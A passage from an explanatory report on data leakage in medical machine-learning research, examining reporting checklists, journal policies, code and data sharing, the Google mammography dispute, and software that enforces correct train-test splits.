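If the innocent explanation is right, the papers marked "not applicable" should have as many images as patients. The umbrella review team have published their dataset, so anyone could look up those papers and check. Until someone does, it is reasonable to suspect that both explanations are partly right, since many of the pooled reviews cover MRI or CT, where researchers often cut each scan into slices.

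Over the whole period, authors became somewhat more likely to state the level. Reporting of preprocessing steps (item 9) declined after 2020, although the trend was weak. Authors may now regard the steps in standard software as too familiar to mention. The decline could also be an artefact of combining 421 verdicts from 15 reviews with different readers and topics. *Leading Towards a Translation Readiness Framework*, a review of eye-disease studies, found that 95% of the studies using retinal photographs described their preprocessing, as did 83% of those using optical coherence tomography.

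Two of the 11 neglected items are also relevant to leakage. Most papers did not explain how missing data were handled, and most did not describe the patients in each set. A table of the patients in each set would often reveal people who appear in more than one set.

### TRIPOD+AI and the effect of the scoring rule

Reviewers have also begun to grade studies against the 2024 TRIPOD+AI guideline. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues, 2026) graded 22 machine-learning studies that predicted how COVID-19 patients would fare. The studies reported an average of 28% of the applicable items. All 22 appeared before the guideline, so the figure is a baseline and doesn't measure whether authors follow it. The table lists the items most relevant to leakage.

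| TRIPOD+AI item | Studies that fully reported it, of 22 |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing and quality checks (7) | 3 |
| Choice of the initial inputs (9a) | 11 |
| Handling of missing data (11) | 2 |
| How the authors used and divided the data (12a) | 1 |
| Steps in building the model, including tuning (12c) | 1 |
| Participants and outcomes in each analysis (21) | 9 |

These counts probably overstate how many papers left their splits undisclosed. Partheniadis and colleagues credited an item only if a paper reported every part of it, and some parts have nothing to do with leakage. Item 7 also covers whether preprocessing was similar across social groups, and item 12a includes sample-size requirements, which no study addressed. The last row is more informative because it covers the numbers that can reveal whether training and test sets share patients. Thirteen of the 22 papers did not fully report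 those numbers.

Other reviewers have found much higher adherence to the same guideline. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of research on cancer patients, reported an average of 60% across 28 studies. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses*, on oesophageal cancer, reported a median of 65% across 30 studies. The specialties differ, but the scoring rule can also produce such a gap. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) scored 37 health-research manuscripts under two rules. Counting partly reported items as reported raised average completeness from 57% to 75% in one group and from 50% to 71% in the other. Percentages from different reviews are therefore hard to compare.

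Studies can also be rated well overall and still leave out details that matter for leakage. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies on sepsis in intensive care, rated 41 as good for overall reporting but found that many of the 75 gave too little information to reproduce the full modelling procedure. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure* found that 26 of 50 studies did not make clear whether any data were missing and how the researchers had handled this.

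Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, compared 214 abstracts on AI in orthopaedics from the 18 months before the TRIPOD+AI guideline with 308 from the 18 months after. None of the four items he checked improved significantly. The share of abstracts that gave the number of participants fell from 82% to 75%, a change that chance could explain. This is an early and limited test, because he graded only the abstracts and the later group probably includes papers submitted before the guideline existed.

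### How well do the graders agree?

All of these percentages depend on graders' judgments about whether a paper reported enough. More than one person graded the papers in 28 of the 33 reviews of CLAIM adherence, but only three of those 28 reviews analyzed how reliable the grading was. Two of the three measured agreement between graders and found it high, at 0.82 and above 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

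*Deep learning in rib fracture imaging* reviewed 25 studies using a ten-item checklist. The reviewers judged that 68% of the studies had fully described how they partitioned the data. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.77, but was only 0.19 on whether a study had explained its model's decisions. In *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues found low agreement between people using PROBAST, the risk-of-bias tool.

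The lack of measured agreement between graders matters most for small differences and trends. A shift of a few points between years could come from a change of graders. High agreement on total scores also doesn't show that two graders would agree on a single item, such as the level at which the data were split.

### When authors grade themselves

*Self-reporting with checklists in artificial intelligence research on medical imaging* (Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli, 2024) examined 118 papers that cited CLAIM. Only 12 included a supplementary checklist that the authors had completed for their own paper, 70 mentioned some kind of adherence without supplying a checklist, and 36 cited CLAIM for unrelated reasons.

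The team then compared the 12 checklists with the papers, item by item. On average, 81% of the claims were correct, ranging from 57% to 93%. For a 42-item checklist, that average means about eight wrong entries per paper.

The gap between self-reported and confirmed scores was wider for CLEAR, the radiomics guideline. Kocak, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR guideline for radiomics*, found that 26 of the 45 papers that used CLEAR for reporting included a completed checklist. The median self-reported score was 91%, but the average score an expert panel could confirm was 66%. According to the self-reports, three items were each covered in fewer than half of the papers. After the panel's check, that number rose to 15. Most of these 15 items concerned open science, such as sharing code and data.

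Both audits cover papers whose authors published a checklist. Those authors are probably more careful than average, so a bare statement that a study "followed CLAIM" deserves less trust than these figures suggest. Partheniadis and colleagues reviewed 53 COVID-19 studies, 22 using machine learning and 31 using conventional statistics, and found 16 such statements about TRIPOD and seven completed checklists.

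Carelessness can explain many of the wrong entries. The introduction to *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) cites earlier research in which many authors saw a checklist for observational studies as a time-consuming administrative requirement. Authors may also have an incentive to tick "yes". *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists submitted to natural language processing conferences and found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Better papers may have both more "yes" answers and a higher chance of acceptance, but authors who notice the pattern could still conclude that ticking "yes" helps.

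### What happens when a journal insists

Magnusson and colleagues also compared reporting before and after a standard was introduced, in the field closest to medical machine learning for which there is such evidence. After the conferences introduced their checklist in 2020, more authors reported their models' settings and scores on the tuning data. Stronger studies of the same question cover animal experiments and clinical trials, so their results may not apply directly to medical machine learning.

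In May 2013, the Nature journals began to require a completed checklist from authors revising a life-science paper. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers from before and after the change with papers on similar topics in other journals. For animal experiments, it checked whether each paper covered random allocation, blinding, sample size calculation and excluded animals. The number of Nature papers that covered all the relevant points rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 181, while in the other journals it was 1 of 164 before and 1 of 189 after. A general improvement across science is therefore an unlikely explanation, but more than four-fifths of the later Nature papers still omitted at least one relevant point.

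A randomised trial at another journal, PLOS ONE, found a much weaker effect. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research either to normal handling or to a request for a completed checklist. No manuscript in either group met the whole guideline. Compliance improved on only one of the guideline's 38 items, the animals' living conditions, from 52% to 74% of papers.

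The PLOS ONE checklist was longer than Nature's, and authors received it at submission instead of revision. A manuscript went forward even if its authors ignored two requests to complete the checklist, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Any of these differences could explain the weaker result at PLOS ONE, as could the lack of randomisation in the Nature study.

Later trials suggest that checking the manuscript against the guideline is important. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) randomised 24 reports of clinical trials submitted to BMJ Open. For half of them, a researcher who knew the guideline well checked eight items against the text and sent the authors specific requests, such as stating exactly who was blinded. Those papers adequately reported 7.0 of the eight items on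 average, compared with 5.7 after ordinary review. The trial was small, and the team had to assume final scores for six papers that the journal rejected. Each check took an average of 87 minutes.

Simpler measures have not been shown to improve reporting. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials in which journals emailed reviewers the ten most important guideline items and asked them to look for each one. Across 421 published articles, the reminders made almost no difference (69% against 67% of items reported in one trial, 46% in both groups in the other). Struthers and colleagues gave authors a writing template containing the guideline's items. Completeness was seven points higher than with a simple recommendation, but the confidence interval was wide, from five points lower to 18 points higher,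 because only 37 of the 130 participants sent in a manuscript.

For leakage, this evidence favours having a named person at the journal check for the five facts and ask for any that are missing. That editor would have fewer items to check than Blanco and colleagues did, but would need to know enough about machine learning to see that "divided 80/20" doesn't explain how the data were split. No trial has tested this approach on medical machine-learning papers.

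### Complete reporting and correct methods

A checklist measures reporting, so authors who state that they split their data by image satisfy CLAIM's item on the split. When the Edinburgh researchers assessed the Nature papers, they likewise credited a paper for stating that nobody was blinded.

A high CLAIM score can falsely reassure readers. A paper that omitted only its preprocessing steps and the level at which the data were split could still report 40 of CLAIM's 42 items, or 95%, because the item on funding counts as much as the item on the split. If its authors also say they followed CLAIM, a doctor may take that as evidence that the model works.

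Some evidence suggests that better-reported studies are also better done. *Artificial intelligence for MRI stroke detection* found that studies at low risk of bias reported 84% of the items in MI-CLAIM, while the others reported 63%. But reviewers judge both reporting and risk of bias from the same text, so a poorly described study is likely to do badly on both, however well it was done. Langenhuijsen and colleagues found that the risk of bias in prediction studies stayed about the same over time, despite influential publications on better methods. *Reporting checklists* (2026), a commentary on the umbrella review, concludes that it remains unclear whether endorsing CLAIM improves either reporting or methods.

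A self-graded checklist can be useful even when some entries are wrong, because readers can challenge a stated claim but not an omission. Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument for their info sheets. Kocak's teams could count the wrong entries in the checklists they audited only because authors had answered each item. Brunekreef, by contrast, spent months trying to learn how Ha and colleagues had split their breast scans. If the paper had said "by slice", he could have discounted the result right away, and if it had said "by patient", he would have had a specific claim to test.

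This is a good reason to ask for the facts, but a weaker reason to grade papers by the share of items they report. A reader worried about leakage learns more from one sentence saying whether the data were split by patient than from a compliance score of 95%. The Shanghai radiologists make the related point that checklists exist more to guide research in progress than to grade it afterwards. A team that reads the question about patients before splitting its data can still split it correctly and avoid a possible rerun of the study at submission.

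The reply also holds only if someone can test the claim. The audits compared checklists with papers, not with what the researchers did. If authors had wrongly written "we split by patient" in both the checklist and the paper, the auditors would have confirmed the entry. They would have needed the code, the data or the team's records to find the error.

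## Would sharing code, data and patient splits settle the matter?

Sharing would establish some of the five facts but not others, depending on what the authors share. Calls for openness often ask for code, data and results together, but each helps answer a different part of the leakage question.

### What a reader can learn from each kind of release

The table lists which of the five facts a careful reader could establish from each item alone. A container packages a study's code and data with the exact software versions, so that others can rerun the whole analysis.

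| What the authors release | Unit of the split | Order of preprocessing and split | Data used by each fitted step | Data that guided model selection | How often the team scored the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model and the code to run it | No | No | No | No | No |
| Training code | Usually | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| List of the patients in each set | Yes | No | No | No | No |
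| Data | No | No | No | No | No |
| Container | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Saved predictions, with patient and fold numbers | Yes, for cross-validation | No | No | No | No |
| Complete log of every training run | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Training code is the most informative single item to share because it shows the steps in the order they run, but it has to start from the raw data. If the script begins by loading records that are already cleaned and split, readers can't see how the team prepared them.

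A list of the patients in each set is much easier to produce. Researchers give each patient an arbitrary ID and publish the IDs for the training, tuning and test sets. Any ID that appears in more than one set reveals a shared patient. This works even when the scans are private, but readers have to trust that the list matches the split the team used and that a patient who came back for a second visit kept the same ID. If the data are public, readers can check the IDs against the original release.

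Some authors publish the random seed instead of a list of the patients in each split. Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues (2026) note in *PRAISE*, a guide to rerunning published models, that recording the seed makes a random split reproducible. But readers need the same data and compatible software to regenerate the split, and they need neither to read a list.

Saved predictions can also show how the data were split when a study uses cross-validation, because every record is used as test data once. If Ha and colleagues had published the prediction for each of their 3,107 breast MRI slices with a patient number and a fold number, Brunekreef could have seen at once whether any patient's slices were spread across several folds.

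The data alone establish none of the five facts. An investigator can use the data to rerun the method under both kinds of split and measure the difference in performance, as Yagis and colleagues did for Hon and Khan's Alzheimer's study, but that takes far more work than reading a list.

### How much do researchers release?

Most medical machine-learning papers share no code, data or patient splits, and what authors share most readily is often the least useful for finding leakage. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (2025) covers 268 studies. Of the traditional regression models, 73.3% were available, probably because a paper can print a regression formula in full. Only 13 of the 113 deep-learning studies (11.5%) shared a trained model, and 25 (22%) shared training code.

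*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, found that 65 of 371 studies (17.5%) shared code, including partial code and code that authors offered on request. The radiology survey was stricter. When one team offered its networks on request, the reviewers wrote to them, learned that access required a signed agreement with limits on use, and counted the model as unavailable.

The cancer-imaging review reports a positive shift over time. The rate for 2017 to 2023 was 27 of 171 studies (15.8%), which leaves 38 of the other 200 (19%). A three-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance.

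Other specialties share less. In *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a 2025 review of 153 studies on cervical cancer, code was available for six (3.9%) and data for 20 (13%). *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research* (2025) cites an estimate that fewer than 0.5% of all medical research studies published since 2016 shared their analysis code.

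Public data don't make up for missing code. *Review of deep learning models for Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026) reports that about 90% of its studies used public brain-scan collections but only three supplied complete preprocessing scripts. Eight released code or trained models, six offered them on request and 16 did neither. The review mentions 70 studies, but these counts add up to 30, which also fits its percentages. Earlier, Roy, Banville and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep learning-based electroencephalography analysis* that more than half of 156 EEG papers used public data, yet most would be hard or impossible to reproduce because code or data were missing.

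Released code also has to work. The same 2025 article on medical research cites reviews in which 17% to 82% of papers that shared both code and data were reproducible. If the highest rate applied to all 65 cancer-imaging studies that shared something, an outsider could reproduce about 53 of the 371 studies, or one in seven, compared with about 11 at the lowest rate.

Rerunning a study may become easier. Achterweust and colleagues designed their guide for scientists who can't program, expecting that an implementation would rarely work the first time. Three chemistry undergraduates and their tutor, none with programming experience, used it to reproduce and extend a published model of how enzymes bind other molecules. This was a single model from outside medicine, chosen for a demonstration, so it is weak evidence about the typical medical paper.

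### The dispute over Google's mammography study

The best-known argument about withheld code in medical AI concerned a system for reading mammograms. In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system outperformed radiologists in some settings, but they released neither the training code nor the data. In October, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues argued in the same journal, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, that the missing material undermined the study's scientific value.

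McKinney and colleagues wrote that releasing the training code was not possible because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They said that their supplement described the experiments in enough detail for others to replicate them with public software. Google's reasons for not sharing the data were the licences on the two datasets and the sensitivity of patients' health records, according to VentureBeat's *Google's breast cancer-predicting AI research is useless without transparency, critics say*.

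Haibe-Kains and colleagues disputed the claim about the supplement by listing what was missing. For each of the system's three networks, they looked for six training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the network. Two of the 18 entries did not apply. Of the other 16, the paper gave seven, left one unclear and omitted eight. It also omitted the settings for augmentation.

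They accepted that the law restricts the sharing of health records, but argued that Google could have released the model's predictions together with the true diagnoses, or let a few independent investigators examine the data. They suggested sharing the code in containers, or publishing it with small artificial examples even if nobody outside Google could run it. They acknowledged that a trained network can reveal information about the patients in its training data, and pointed to differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit how much anyone can infer about one person.

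Google has a stronger case for withholding the data than the code. A company can't publish records it holds under someone else's licence. But even if the code depends on internal systems, readers can check it for leakage without running it, by looking at whether the data were split before augmentation and which data each step used.

The critics' list has little to do with leakage. Knowing every learning rate would help someone rebuild the networks, but it would not establish any of the five facts. The augmentation settings are more relevant. According to VentureBeat, the critics thought that augmentation might have produced several instances of the same patient and biased the results. That would be leakage only if copies of one patient ended up on both sides of the split, and the critics had no evidence of this. One sentence from Google saying whether it split the data before or after augmentation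 would have answered their concern.

### What journals require

Haibe-Kains and colleagues said journals share the responsibility and must hold authors to standards of reproducibility. They gave as an example to follow genomics, where researchers have shared sensitive datasets and complicated code for decades under guidelines that journals and institutions enforce.

Medical imaging has relied more on recommendations. Editors at the journals of the Radiological Society of North America advised authors to share code, but *Artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* (2023) cites studies in which fewer than a third of articles shared code and documented their methods adequately. The review suggests that journals require code at submission and check during peer review that it works.

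A sharing requirement can also have a large exemption. Celi, Citi and colleagues (2019), in *The PLOS ONE collection on machine learning in health and biomedicine*, required papers in their collection to share code and data "as far as possible". Google's reasons for withholding its material would probably satisfy that wording. A rule requiring the patient codes in each set would leave less room for exemptions, since a list of codes contains no health records and depends on no special hardware.

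### Complete code can still hide a leak

Code can run perfectly and still contain a leak, as it did in the four flawed civil war papers. Kapoor and Narayanan see a more modest advantage in working code, which is that investigators find errors sooner when they don't first have to get the program to run.

Even error-free code may give a false picture of a study. Suppose a team splits its data by patient, fits every step on the training set, and checks the test scores of 20 networks. It then writes a script that trains only the best network and scores it once. Readers who run the script will get the reported score and see a correct split, correct preprocessing and a single use of the test set, but no trace of the other 19 networks. A container would not reveal them either, because it would rerun the same script.

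The team may not have meant to hide anything, since programmers normally delete failed attempts before publishing. A reader may notice a gap, such as a learning rate of 0.0003 with no search in the code that could have produced it. That is a reason to ask the authors how they chose the value, since they may have used a tuning set in a script they didn't keep.

Experiment-tracking software, which automatically records the settings and scores of each run, would preserve this history. The record can be incomplete, because researchers can run experiments outside the software or remove entries before release. But they make it while they work, so they don't have to reconstruct the history years later, as they might when writing a methods section.

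### Keeping the test data out of reach

Researchers can also design a study so that the test patients can't influence the model, whatever the team does during development. Wen and colleagues did this in the experiments that accompanied their Alzheimer's survey. They divided their data at the start, chose their models on the training and tuning sets, and did not use the test sets until peer review had ended. They also released the code and the trained models.

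Networks that read whole scans or three-dimensional parts of them performed about equally well. Networks that read single slices did worse, and none of the networks beat a support vector machine, an older and simpler method. The models worked on similar populations from other studies but not on groups recruited under different criteria. Reviewers had to judge the work without the final scores, so a high score could not influence them. The procedure's one weak point is that the scans came from collections open to researchers, so outsiders have to take the team's word that nobody looked at the test scans early.

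A contest removes that weakness, because an independent organiser keeps the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend contests where possible, with everyone given the same training data and measure of success, and nobody seeing the test set before the end. A team whose own split leaked will score badly. But it is expensive to collect and label patient data that have never been public, and Kapoor and Narayanan warn that fields organised around contests tend to pursue one accuracy measure and neglect other goals.

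The organisers also have to limit submissions, because entrants who get a score each time can submit many versions and keep whichever scores best by chance. The breast MRI contest prevented this by allowing only one entry per team. Contests can't protect against faults in the organisers' own data, such as an input that gives away the diagnosis in both the training and test sets.

Google's mammography system eventually had an external test, reported in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), on 115,973 women from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%. Both detection rates are low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and also counted cancers that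 appeared after the screening.

A result like this is much better evidence that the system works than its training code would have been. It doesn't settle whether leakage affected the 2020 score, because the researchers tested version 1.2 and chose a new cut-off at each screening service. In a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Google had used 10,000 cases from each of two centres to choose the cut-offs, so the researchers removed all of those women's records before drawing the test sample. They could do this only because they knew which patients Google had used, so external testing may also depend on a list of the patients already used.

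*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), a summary from Google Research, describes work that most research teams have nowhere near the resources to do. The work drew on a starting pool of 125,000 women and included a further trial at 12 working clinics, where the system read 9,266 new cases without affecting anyone's care. In that trial, current mammograms differed from the older ones, and the researchers had to adjust the cut-offs. A model can therefore pass a clean test on old data and still need correction before doctors use it.

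### Software that rejects steps in the wrong order

The easiest safeguard might be software that blocks leaky analyses. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, proposes eight operations for tabular data, with versions for Python and R. One operation, "split", divides a table into training, tuning and test sets, and the software records a digital fingerprint of each. The operation that trains a model accepts only data with a recorded fingerprint and stops with an error if it receives the test set. Researchers can score models on the tuning set as often as they need, and the software counts the attempts. A separate operation scores the test set and can be run only once.

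Roth contrasts this with scikit-learn, a standard Python library. Its tools can refit the preprocessing correctly in each round of cross-validation, but a researcher can score 20 models on the test set and keep the best without a warning. The R framework tidymodels comes closer, with a function meant for a single final test, but using it is optional. Thresholdout, a method by Dwork and colleagues, is less strict than Roth's rule because it allows repeated queries to a test set, while limiting the total information the answers can reveal.

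If researchers stay within the eight operations, the software controls the order of steps, the data each step uses, the choice of model and the number of test scores. They still have to choose the unit of the split themselves. One version of the split operation keeps groups such as patients together, but the ordinary version accepts any table. A researcher who gives the ordinary version 600 rows from 30 patients will get a leaky split and no error message. Roth's software also doesn't cover images, where this mistake has inflated scores the most.

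Roth lists five known gaps, and a researcher could fall into some of them by accident:

- Restarting the program erases the record that the test set has been used.
- Some types of column can't be fingerprinted, and the checks then don't work.
- The limit of one use applies to each test set, so scores on different test sets can still guide the choice of a model.
- Splitting the same table again with a new random seed creates a new test set, which the software will score without complaint.
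- The software can't recognise a column that someone derived from the diagnoses before the split.

Repeated splitting would let a team try several seeds and report the best, the kind of selection by luck that Roth's own benchmark measured. The last gap weakens Roth's claim that the software rejects feature selection on the whole table. If a radiomics team chose its 50 best features with another program and then gave the reduced table to "split", the software could not detect how the team had chosen them.

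The method also needs enough patients. Below about 30, Roth considers a separate test set statistically pointless and instead uses cross-validation that leaves out one patient at a time. Between 30 and 199, he recommends cross-validation with at most three candidate models. Many of the medical studies most vulnerable to leakage are in that range.

Nobody has yet measured whether the software, which Roth develops and distributes, reduces errors. He suggests a trial in which two groups of about 25 students write the same analysis, one group with his software and the other with scikit-learn. A program would then check their code for leakage with the group labels removed. He accepts that the trial might find no difference, and that his design would then be correct but of little practical use.
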